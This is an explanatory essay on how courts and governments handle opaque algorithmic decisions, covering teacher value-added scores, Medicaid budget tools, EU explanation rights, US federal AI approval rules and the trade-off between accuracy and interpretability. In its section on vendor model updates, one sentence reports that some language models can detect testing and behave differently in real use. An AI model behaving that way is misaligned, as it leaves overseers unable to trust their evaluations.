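From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results grew compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated these "value-added" scores and kept its source code secret from the teachers and the district. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

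In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district did not audit the scores either. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Even when the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for all teachers, which could change everyone else's scores. The court relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers had a right to test the samples themselves.

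Trade secrecy was the main obstacle in Houston, and the lack of an audit made it worse. For this claim, the court defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method from the right data. A plain-language explanation of a teacher's low score would not have let anyone check the calculation or the data. A very complicated formula might have been acceptable if the teachers' expert could have rerun it.

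The court said it could not force SAS to reveal its secrets, but that the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". It rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The court refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, but did not issue a final judgment against the district. The two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended, in practice, dismissals over value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

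An Idaho agency got into trouble over a calculation that was easy to follow. The state's Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in institutions. Assessors filled in a form about each person's needs, and software converted it into an annual budget by adding and subtracting fixed amounts. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), one woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments for other needs.

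The state attached this calculation to the notice it sent each participant, but the courts found the notice inadequate. Participants could see how the software had arrived at this year's budget, but not why it was lower than last year's. In a ruling quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, the judge said the notice gave only a "general explanation that several factors may have affected" a budget, without specifying which ones had affected that person's. The state appealed, arguing that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. An appeals court disagreed and upheld most of the injunction against the cuts, in a decision partly recorded in Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

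The tool was also unreliable. Idaho started with 3,512 participants' records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that its statistical software could use only 733. Officials estimated that the tool gave between 10 and 15 percent of participants too little money, but they never checked the actual number. Before the state stopped having people reconsider budgets, 62 percent of those reconsidered went up. In 2016 the court ruled that the tool's unreliability violated due process and ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

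Secrecy played a smaller part in Idaho than bad data, a lack of testing and missing reasons, which were the main obstacles. Assessors scored people's abilities with a copyrighted booklet, which the state did not let participants copy or use as evidence at appeal hearings. The court weighed the publisher's possible losses against the risk of error and decided that participants must be able to use the relevant pages, perhaps under a confidentiality order. The main obstacles have been expensive to fix. The court awarded the plaintiffs about $400,000 in interim legal fees, and in 2024, eight years after a settlement, it appointed a special master to speed up work on a new system, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs.

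In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm that sorted disabled people into groups to decide how many hours of home care they received. In a lawsuit summarised in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), recipients alleged that the change cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the notice did not mention the nature and significance of the change in method.

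The ruling stopped the state only briefly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that legislators approved an emergency rule later the same week. The judge held the agency in contempt for continuing to use the formula, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2 because the emergency rule had complied with the order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The obstacle was poor public documentation, which an agency can fix without explaining any individual's hours of care.

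In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The company would not disclose how COMPAS weighed its inputs, but the court reasoned that the defendant, Eric Loomis, could check the answers about himself that went into the tool and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits in future cases and said that the score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

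Houston also argued that its score was only one factor among several, but the court did not believe it because the district had a target for removing low-scoring teachers. The two rulings suggest that an agency can leave more unexplained when a score really is secondary, and that a court may check whether it is. Secrecy was the obstacle in both *Loomis* and Houston. No agency in the four cases lost because the mathematics was too complex for anyone to explain.

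### The right to an explanation in Europe

The Dutch government lost a similar case because of its secrecy. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from several public bodies, including tax, benefits and housing data, to identify people who might be committing fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but without information about the model it could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the system discriminated. It also could not verify the state's claim that SyRI did not use self-learning methods. The government did not appeal.

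European law also requires companies to explain some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not sufficient. The court suggested that companies might meet the requirement with a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

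A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person can see. This is a middle course between the extremes in Houston, where SAS could keep its secrets but the district could not safely use the scores. The GDPR right mostly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having a person sign off does not necessarily avoid the duty.

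Article 86 of the EU AI Act also lets people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers both companies and public authorities. High-risk uses include law enforcement, migration and access to essential services.

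Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems, which are in the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

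People may find it hard to use the right before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An agency could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply. Systems already in use by December 2027 are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office might therefore claim that its old fraud model is exempt until 2030. No court appears to have settled either question.

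It is also unclear how detailed an explanation of the "main elements" must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must learn enough to challenge the decision effectively. This is close to what the courts required in Houston and Idaho, but Article 86 does not say it explicitly.

### Whether machine learning can satisfy administrative law

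The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that an agency can use an opaque model and still meet its duty to give reasons. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish between showing the public everything inside a model and giving sound reasons for using it. They argue that US law mostly requires sound reasons, which an agency can give by disclosing what it designed the model to predict, what data it used and how well the model performed in tests. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. If a model makes fewer mistakes than officials do, that counts in its favour under the *Mathews* test. Coglianese and Lehr also point out that human judgment, the usual alternative, is opaque too.

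Danielle Citron is more pessimistic. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she argued that automation undermines the safeguards that make agency decisions fair. Programmers can change a policy when they translate it into code, without the public notice that a change in the rules would require. She reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Many systems kept no record of how they reached decisions, so people received notices without usable reasons. Hearing officers also tended to trust the computer. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Citron added that expertise justifies agencies' broad powers, but less so if agencies hand decisions to systems they do not understand.

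Much of the disagreement is about whether evidence that a model works well overall can justify a decision about one person. Such evidence can justify adopting the model, and the Houston court accepted a weak version of that argument when it allowed blunt tools. But the court also insisted that each teacher be able to find errors in their own score. In the Idaho case, the judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics" when the state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget.

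Coglianese and Lehr seem to be right that US law doesn't prohibit machine learning or require agencies to explain every calculation. But their argument assumes that an agency has tested its model and can disclose the results, which Houston and Idaho had not done. Citron's examples were mostly conventional software with fixed rules. They support her view that automation can erode due process, but they also suggest the damage often comes from poor records and careless management rather than from models nobody can understand.

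Even when an agency explains its model correctly, the reason it sends the claimant may not be a lawful one. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a formal check to look for this failure in California's food assistance notices, using 50 disputed decisions from the state's public record of appeals. When a reason fails, their program identifies the legal provision it does not satisfy, without needing access to the system that made the decision. But a reason could pass the check even if it had nothing to do with why the agency refused the claim.

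### AI-assisted rulemaking

Agencies also have to give reasons when they write or repeal general rules. They must usually publish a proposal, consider public comments, respond to the significant ones and explain the final rule. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A year later, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation.

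An agency must meet the same legal standard to repeal a rule as to issue one. In *State Farm*, the Reagan administration had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, and the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone. If a language model summarises 50,000 comments and leaves out the one that identifies a serious safety problem, the agency may fail to respond to that comment, and a court could strike down the rule. The agency could not excuse the omission by blaming the software.

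Using AI to draft the explanation creates a less visible problem, because a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any choice, including one that officials made for other reasons. If an official reads the draft, checks it against the evidence and adopts its reasoning, the agency has probably done what the law requires, much as it would if a junior employee had written the draft. If nobody has done this, the published reasons are not really the agency's. A challenger would struggle to prove this, because courts normally presume that officials acted properly and rarely allow challengers to question them about their thinking.

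### What lenders have to tell people they refuse

Some US companies use statistical models even though they have long had a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they have a right to request those reasons. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, such as "length of employment" or "delinquent credit obligations". The official commentary on the rule advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

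Lenders have used credit scores under these rules for decades. Some now use machine learning and apply separate methods to turn a model's output into a short list of reasons. A legal duty to explain individual decisions therefore does not make models unusable, but it probably affects which models lenders choose and how much they invest in producing reasons.

However, lenders have a lighter duty than public agencies. Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and the applicant has no right to a hearing at which the lender must defend its decision. A lender can also refuse someone because of almost any factor that predicts missed payments, if it obeys anti-discrimination law. Frequent moves could be an acceptable reason for refusing a loan, but not for refusing rent support.

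The housing agency could therefore use lenders' methods to tell caseworkers why the model flagged a claim. To refuse the claim, the agency would still need evidence that the tenant had broken a rule, which caseworkers would have to find outside the model.

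## How US agencies approve an AI system, and when testing can replace explanation

A US federal agency can put a model into routine use even if it can't explain any of the model's individual outputs. If the model affects people's rights or safety, the agency mainly has to produce test results, a written assessment and the signature of an official who accepts the remaining risk. The rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The fraud-scoring model from the housing example illustrates them, assuming the housing agency is federal.

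### Whether the model is high-impact

M-25-21 does not apply to software that only follows rules people wrote, so it does not cover the agency's old check for a 10 percent income gap. It covers the model because the model learned from data, and would do so even if the model were very simple.

The strict requirements apply only to high-impact AI, so the agency first has to decide whether the score is a principal basis for its decisions. OMB presumes that AI with this role is high-impact in certain fields, including detecting fraud against government services and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. An official who thinks a use in one of these fields is not high-impact has to notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the Chief AI Officer can overrule the official.

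If the housing agency stops payments to everyone who scores above 50, the score is clearly a principal basis for the decision. This is less clear if the score only determines which files a caseworker opens, because the agency could argue that any refusal rests on what the caseworker finds. The caseworker's involvement doesn't settle the matter, since Vought states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But Vought adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in one of the listed fields without its output being a principal basis for any decision. These passages may help explain why offices have read the definition differently.

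In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies a generous reading of when an AI output counts as a principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), an output generally doesn't count if an official independently reviews the data behind it, evaluates its "decisional logic" and then adopts it. Under this reading, even AI that assesses individual job applicants is usually exempt from the requirements. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can greatly affect who gets a job and still avoid the safeguards.

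OPM's guidance is about hiring, but a benefits agency that adopted the same reading and applied it literally would need to understand its model better to avoid the safeguards than to comply with them. A caseworker who has only the number 62 cannot evaluate the logic behind it. In practice, officials may take "decisional logic" to mean whatever reasoning appears in an AI-written summary, which may not be how the model reached its recommendation.

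### The seven minimum practices

If the housing agency accepts that its model is high-impact, it has to follow seven practices.

| Minimum practice | What the housing agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the model in a way that reflects real use, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the model's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on claimants |
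| Ongoing monitoring | Check for worse performance, unlawful effects and changes in the data |
| Training | Teach caseworkers to interpret a score and act on it |
| Human oversight | Decide when a person must step in, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Offer claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let caseworkers and the public comment on the system, where appropriate |

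None of these requires the agency to explain an individual output. The training requirement comes closest, but the agency could meet it with a manual stating that about 30 percent of claims scoring above 50 are fraudulent. A reviewer can also decide an appeal from the tenant's documents without knowing why the model flagged the claim.

Explainability does appear elsewhere in M-25-21, in an instruction to update internal technology policies. Agencies should aim, "where possible", for models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable". This is a policy goal, and no one has to show that a particular model meets it. OMB says the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so claimants who want reasons have to rely on the legal duties that courts enforce.

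Human oversight may be the hardest practice to sustain. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

### Testing a model from the outside

Suppose the housing agency bought its model from a vendor that won't share the code, weights or training data. OMB allows for this, but the agency must then use other test methods, such as querying the model and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results.

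The agency could draw 2,000 old claims at random, have investigators establish which were fraudulent, and submit them all to the vendor's service. Suppose the investigators find 200 fraudulent claims and 1,800 honest ones. If the model flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 210 of the honest ones, it has caught 45 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged almost 12 percent of the honest ones.

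The agency can also look at who the 210 flagged honest claimants are. If 300 of the honest claimants had moved in the past year and the model flagged 90 of them, its error rate is 30 percent for recent movers and 8 percent for the other 1,500. The agency would have found a serious weakness without seeing any of the vendor's code. It would have been less likely to find this weakness using only claims that investigators had already chosen to examine, because those reflect the investigators' suspicions.

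An agency can also partly explain a single score by querying the model. If it resubmits the claim that scored 62 without the tenant's three changes of address and gets 41, it knows that the address changes added 21 points. The seven practices don't require this, but an agency that can query a model freely can do it.

Having the vendor run the test is a weaker option because the agency has to trust the reported results. The vendor could also train the model on the test claims if it has seen them, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. M-25-21 encourages agencies to check that vendors don't do this.

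### The independent reviewer and the signature

Someone at the agency who did not help develop the model then reviews the impact assessment and identifies any concerns or gaps. These comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official's signature completes the acceptance. Federal information systems also need a separate security authorisation.

OMB wants officials to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level and suggests choosing people who are accountable for a programme's results. In the housing agency, that person might be the head of benefit payments. They understand the programme and can decide quickly, but they also have a backlog to clear and may be tempted to overlook problems. The reviewer works for the same agency and has no veto.

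An official may still refuse to sign without an explanation of how the model works. M-25-21 allows this, since it sets minimum practices and encourages agencies to add their own. But federal policy does not require such an explanation, so the refusal would reflect the official's or the agency's caution.

### Pilots, waivers and shutdown

Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency should still let people opt in or out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for pilots, so an agency that finds the requirements burdensome has a reason to keep a project in the pilot stage. This might explain some of the many federal uses that have not reached routine operation.

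The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for one system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Cost or inconvenience alone do not seem to be enough. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

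Without an exemption or waiver, an agency must follow all seven practices or safely stop using the AI. OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance.

### The 2024 memorandum and Canada's directive

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). M-25-21 kept much of the older memorandum, including the principal-basis test, waivers and permission to test a model by querying it. But M-24-10 also required agencies using AI that affected people's rights to test whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups, and to offer people a human alternative where practicable.

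When the use of AI led to an adverse decision, such as a refused benefit, agencies also had to notify the person affected and explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. M-25-21 still requires an appeal process but no longer requires the notice. A tenant who doesn't know that a model flagged their claim is unlikely to ask what the model got wrong.

Even M-24-10 required agencies only to meet the duties to explain that they already had, and did not create a general right to an explanation. A footnote said that exact explanations might not be technically feasible and suggested describing the data, the design of the AI and the context of the decision instead. Both administrations thus let agencies use models they could not fully explain.

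Canada goes further. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers systems that assist officials' judgment as well as those that replace it. A department can't avoid the directive by arguing that a person made the final decision. Before launching a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system an impact level from I (little or no effect) to IV (very serious and irreversible effects). In the original directive, the duty to explain grew with the level:

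- at level I, a general explanation of common results, for example on a web page;
- at level II, a meaningful explanation of a refusal if the person asks for one;
- at levels III and IV, a meaningful explanation with every refusal.

Losing rent support can lead to eviction, which is hard to reverse, so the housing model might well be at level III. The tenant would then receive an explanation without having to ask. A 2023 revision added that explanations should cover the system's role and the main factors behind the decision.

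Canada's directive allows a department to use an opaque model if it can work out the principal factors in some other way, such as by querying the model. The department then risks sending people a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model works. Even so, Canada's approach shows that a government can make explanation part of approval and vary the requirement with the stakes, which neither US memorandum does.

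### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had done the most paperwork, filling in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements did not apply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. That left it with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.

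The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for an AI records management system, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet every requirement. These changes may well be corrections, since neither an office assistant nor a filing system obviously decides anything about people's rights. But reclassifying a use also removes the requirements, and it is much quicker than testing.

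Other agencies' statements did not quite match their inventories. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the agency was still developing monitoring and had not completed an independent review. The State Department listed no established appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later faulted its classifications and told it to set up an AI governance board, Bracken reports.

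The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventories and did not reply to FedScoop. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them and matching their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department was still failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

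Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review, although it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the inventories for 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. These systems were not necessarily unsafe or untested, since an agency may have tested a system without recording it, and some agencies supplied missing information in April. No agency in FedScoop's account said it had withdrawn a system because it could not explain the outputs. If opacity keeps federal agencies from using AI, it probably does so before a project reaches formal approval.

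### What vendors have to show an agency

An agency that buys a model can see only what its contract allows. M-25-21 recommends documenting where the training data came from and asking for terms that support monitoring after the purchase, but it doesn't give agencies a right to inspect a vendor's model. Canada's directive requires departments to secure the right to access and test proprietary systems when an audit, investigation or court case makes it necessary.

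In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) issued a standard clause for AI contracts, effective from 19 October. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and can suspend its use at any time. The vendor must report within seven days any material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause also combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer.

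Vendors must also provide documentation and testing methods on request, but these relate to the administration's "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The clause makes outside testing easier, but none of the terms in these accounts requires a vendor to hand over the model's weights or explain an output.

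The GSA's AI contract clause would not help the housing agency. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers products in which a large language model is a material feature, so a fraud score that comes from decision trees, like Rotterdam's, falls outside it. The agency would have to negotiate its own right to test the model, and should do so before signing because officials may not be able to add tests after the award.

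### The case for accuracy

If testing shows that a model works, an agency may not need to know how. The philosopher Alex John London makes this argument for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully knowing why it helps. Trials justify these treatments. Explanations have often misled doctors, because a treatment that makes sense in theory can turn out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that hospitals could harm patients by rejecting a more accurate system in favour of one they can explain. But he would limit black-box systems to tasks where testing has shown they are reliable.

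US regulators authorise some AI medical devices in roughly this way. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It recommends that a primary care clinic either refer the patient to a specialist or repeat the test in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the image first. The FDA relied on a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The device detected about 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and gave the correct result for about 90 percent of those who did not.

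The FDA does not require a trial like this for every device. It clears most AI devices, sometimes on much weaker evidence, because they are similar enough to a product already on the market. Even so, the principle is that a manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective for a stated use, but need not explain the calculation to each patient.

This argument applies only partly to a benefits agency. In the IDx-DR trial, experts graded detailed images of each patient's eyes, so the researchers had a good independent standard for who was ill. Fraud is harder to establish. If investigators mistake a confused tenant for a dishonest one, the error goes into both the training data and the test data, and the model scores well when it repeats that error.

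The FDA is also independent of the company that sells the device, whereas under M-25-21 the agency that wants the model also tests, reviews and approves it. The consequences of a false alarm differ too, since a patient sees a specialist who is trying to help, while a tenant may face an investigation and lose rent support in the meantime. Accuracy that justifies a medical referral may not be enough to justify putting a tenant's rent support at risk.

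### Rudin's reply

According to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, agencies don't usually have to choose between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that for records with meaningful entries, such as age or number of previous offences, a model that people can read is often about as accurate as one they can't. One example is a list of three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted new arrests in Florida data about as well as COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case. If a simple model works equally well, London's argument gives an agency no reason to prefer the opaque one.

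An agency can test whether this is true of a particular task. The housing agency's data are incomes, addresses and dates, the kind Rudin has in mind. The agency could train a simple model on its old claims and run it on the same 2,000 test cases. If the simple model caught 88 fraudulent claims where the vendor's model caught 90, with the same number of false alarms, the agency would gain almost nothing from using the opaque one. M-25-21 requires agencies to compare the expected benefits of AI with their existing processes, but not with a simpler model. Rudin's argument is less convincing for photographs and free text, where readable models have a weaker record.

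Rudin also warns that a model can do well in tests for the wrong reasons. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a second model, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved them. Sending such patients home because of the pattern could have killed some of them.

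More testing on the same records would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern was in those records too and made the predictions more accurate. The researchers found it because they could read the rules. They decided not to use the neural network, partly because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

London's condition that a system should be used only for the task it was tested on offers some protection here. Testing against the records measured how well the model predicted deaths under the care patients had received, which is a different task from deciding who could safely go without that care. But someone has to notice the difference, which is much easier if they can read the model.

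### What a test leaves open

A caseworker or tenant cannot tell from average results whether a particular flag is right, however many tests the agency runs. The number of test cases an agency needs depends on how much harm it will tolerate, but no number of them can justify refusing a particular person. London's argument is therefore strongest when the agency uses the score only to decide which files to open first, and caseworkers find the evidence for any refusal.

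Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the system. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed substantially worse than its developer had reported.

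Conditions can change within one agency too. Suppose employers start reporting income to the tax authority monthly instead of yearly. Seasonal workers now appear to earn far more in some months than they declared for the whole year. The housing model flags 1,600 claims instead of 1,000, but still finds only 300 cases of fraud. The share of correct flags drops from 30 percent to under 19 percent, and 600 more honest tenants come under suspicion.

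The monitoring that M-25-21 requires should catch this eventually. A count of flags would show the jump within weeks, but the agency would not know how many were false until caseworkers finished investigating. An explanation method that showed the income gap driving most of the new flags would point to the cause sooner. An agency could also keep sending a small random sample of claims to investigators to measure the error rate and find fraud the model has started to miss.

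Changes to the model itself cause similar trouble, especially when a vendor runs it and can update it remotely. Under the GSA clause, a vendor could take up to a week to report an update that made the outputs worse, and officials might process thousands of cases in that time. The agency would then need to repeat its tests before relying on the model again. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

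## Why public agencies accept less risk than companies

However many tests an agency runs, someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable. In a US federal agency, that is the official who signs to accept the remaining risk. A manager at a company makes a similar decision, but many people expect the official to be more cautious. Officials who lose more from a failure and gain less from a success have good reason to demand stronger evidence, even if they aren't timid. But agencies have also fielded systems with error rates that few companies would tolerate in their own products, so incentives don't always make agencies careful.

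### Blame for failures and little credit for successes

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians are more anxious to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to claim credit for popular ones. He attributes this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. In elections for US state governors, for example, incumbents lose a marked share of the vote when unemployment rises but gain only slightly when it falls.

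Agency officials don't stand for election, but politicians can pass blame down to them. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that politicians are more willing to blame officials for poor results than to praise them for good ones. They conclude that officials learn to avoid low scores instead of aiming for high ones. Hinterleitner found that British ministers are hard to force out over a controversy because they are usually new to the job and not personally at fault, so critics tend to attack the administration instead.

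Pay probably adds to the imbalance. Pfeifer's *Risk Aversion and Sorting into Public Sector Employment* uses German data to show that people who take risks earn higher wages in the private sector but not in the public sector. If the housing agency's fraud model works, the head of benefit payments will probably earn the same salary as before. If it wrongly stops rent support for hundreds of families, that person may have to explain the error to a legislative committee.

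Blame avoidance can have benefits. In *The Blame Game*, Hood shows how it shapes the way governments present their decisions and organise themselves, but he also argues that blame can help establish who is responsible. An official who fears being blamed for evictions has a reason to ask how often the model is wrong.

Fear of blame can also make AI more attractive to officials. Weaver found that politicians sometimes give up discretion even when keeping it would let them claim credit. Officials can similarly avoid blame by relying on a model. A caseworker who follows a score can say that the computer flagged the claim, but has no such excuse after ignoring a high score and missing a fraud. Fear of blame is therefore most likely to slow the adoption of AI when the blame would fall on the person who approves it.

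Superiors can change who takes the blame if a project fails. Brookings found that supportive supervisors and White House directives under both Biden and Trump often gave federal technologists cover to experiment. This support made officials more willing to proceed, even though the models were no easier to explain.

### Clients who cannot leave and errors that repeat

Customers who are unhappy with a bank's chatbot can switch banks, and people who are refused a loan can try another lender. But a tenant who loses rent support usually has no other housing agency to apply to. The same mistake can therefore do more harm when an agency makes it, especially to people who have no savings.

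Companies can also limit their risk by choosing their customers. An insurer can launch an automated claims service for simple car repairs and leave everything else to its staff, or decline to insure some people. A benefits agency can start with simple cases too, but it eventually has to serve everyone who qualifies, including people with irregular incomes, missing documents or no fixed address. A model is likely to have the least reliable data about these people.

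When clients can't go to a competitor, an agency's errors are worse for the public but may do less damage to the agency, at least at first. A company that treats its customers badly loses revenue, which gives its managers an early warning and a reason to act. An agency keeps its budget and its clients, and may learn about the problem only through complaints, appeals, journalists or lawsuits.

Software also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 100 caseworkers each handle 1,000 housing claims a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of misapplying a new rule. On average, one caseworker gets it wrong and mishandles 1,000 claims. A system that replaced them all and had the same 1 percent chance of error would also mishandle an average of 1,000 claims a year, but it would get all 100,000 wrong in one year out of 100 and none wrong in the others. A cautious official may prefer the caseworkers, whose steady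 trickle of errors probably won't end a career the way a scandal over 100,000 claims could.

Large companies face this problem too, and one advantage of a central system is that engineers can fix it everywhere at once. But a national benefits system may cover everyone in the country who depends on that kind of support, so no unaffected competitor can take over while the agency repairs it.

### How many errors are too many

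A simple model shows how much these incentives could matter. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company gains B = 10 from each right decision that a system makes and loses L = 90 from each wrong one. If the system's error rate is e, the company's average result per decision is:

(1 − e) × B − e × L

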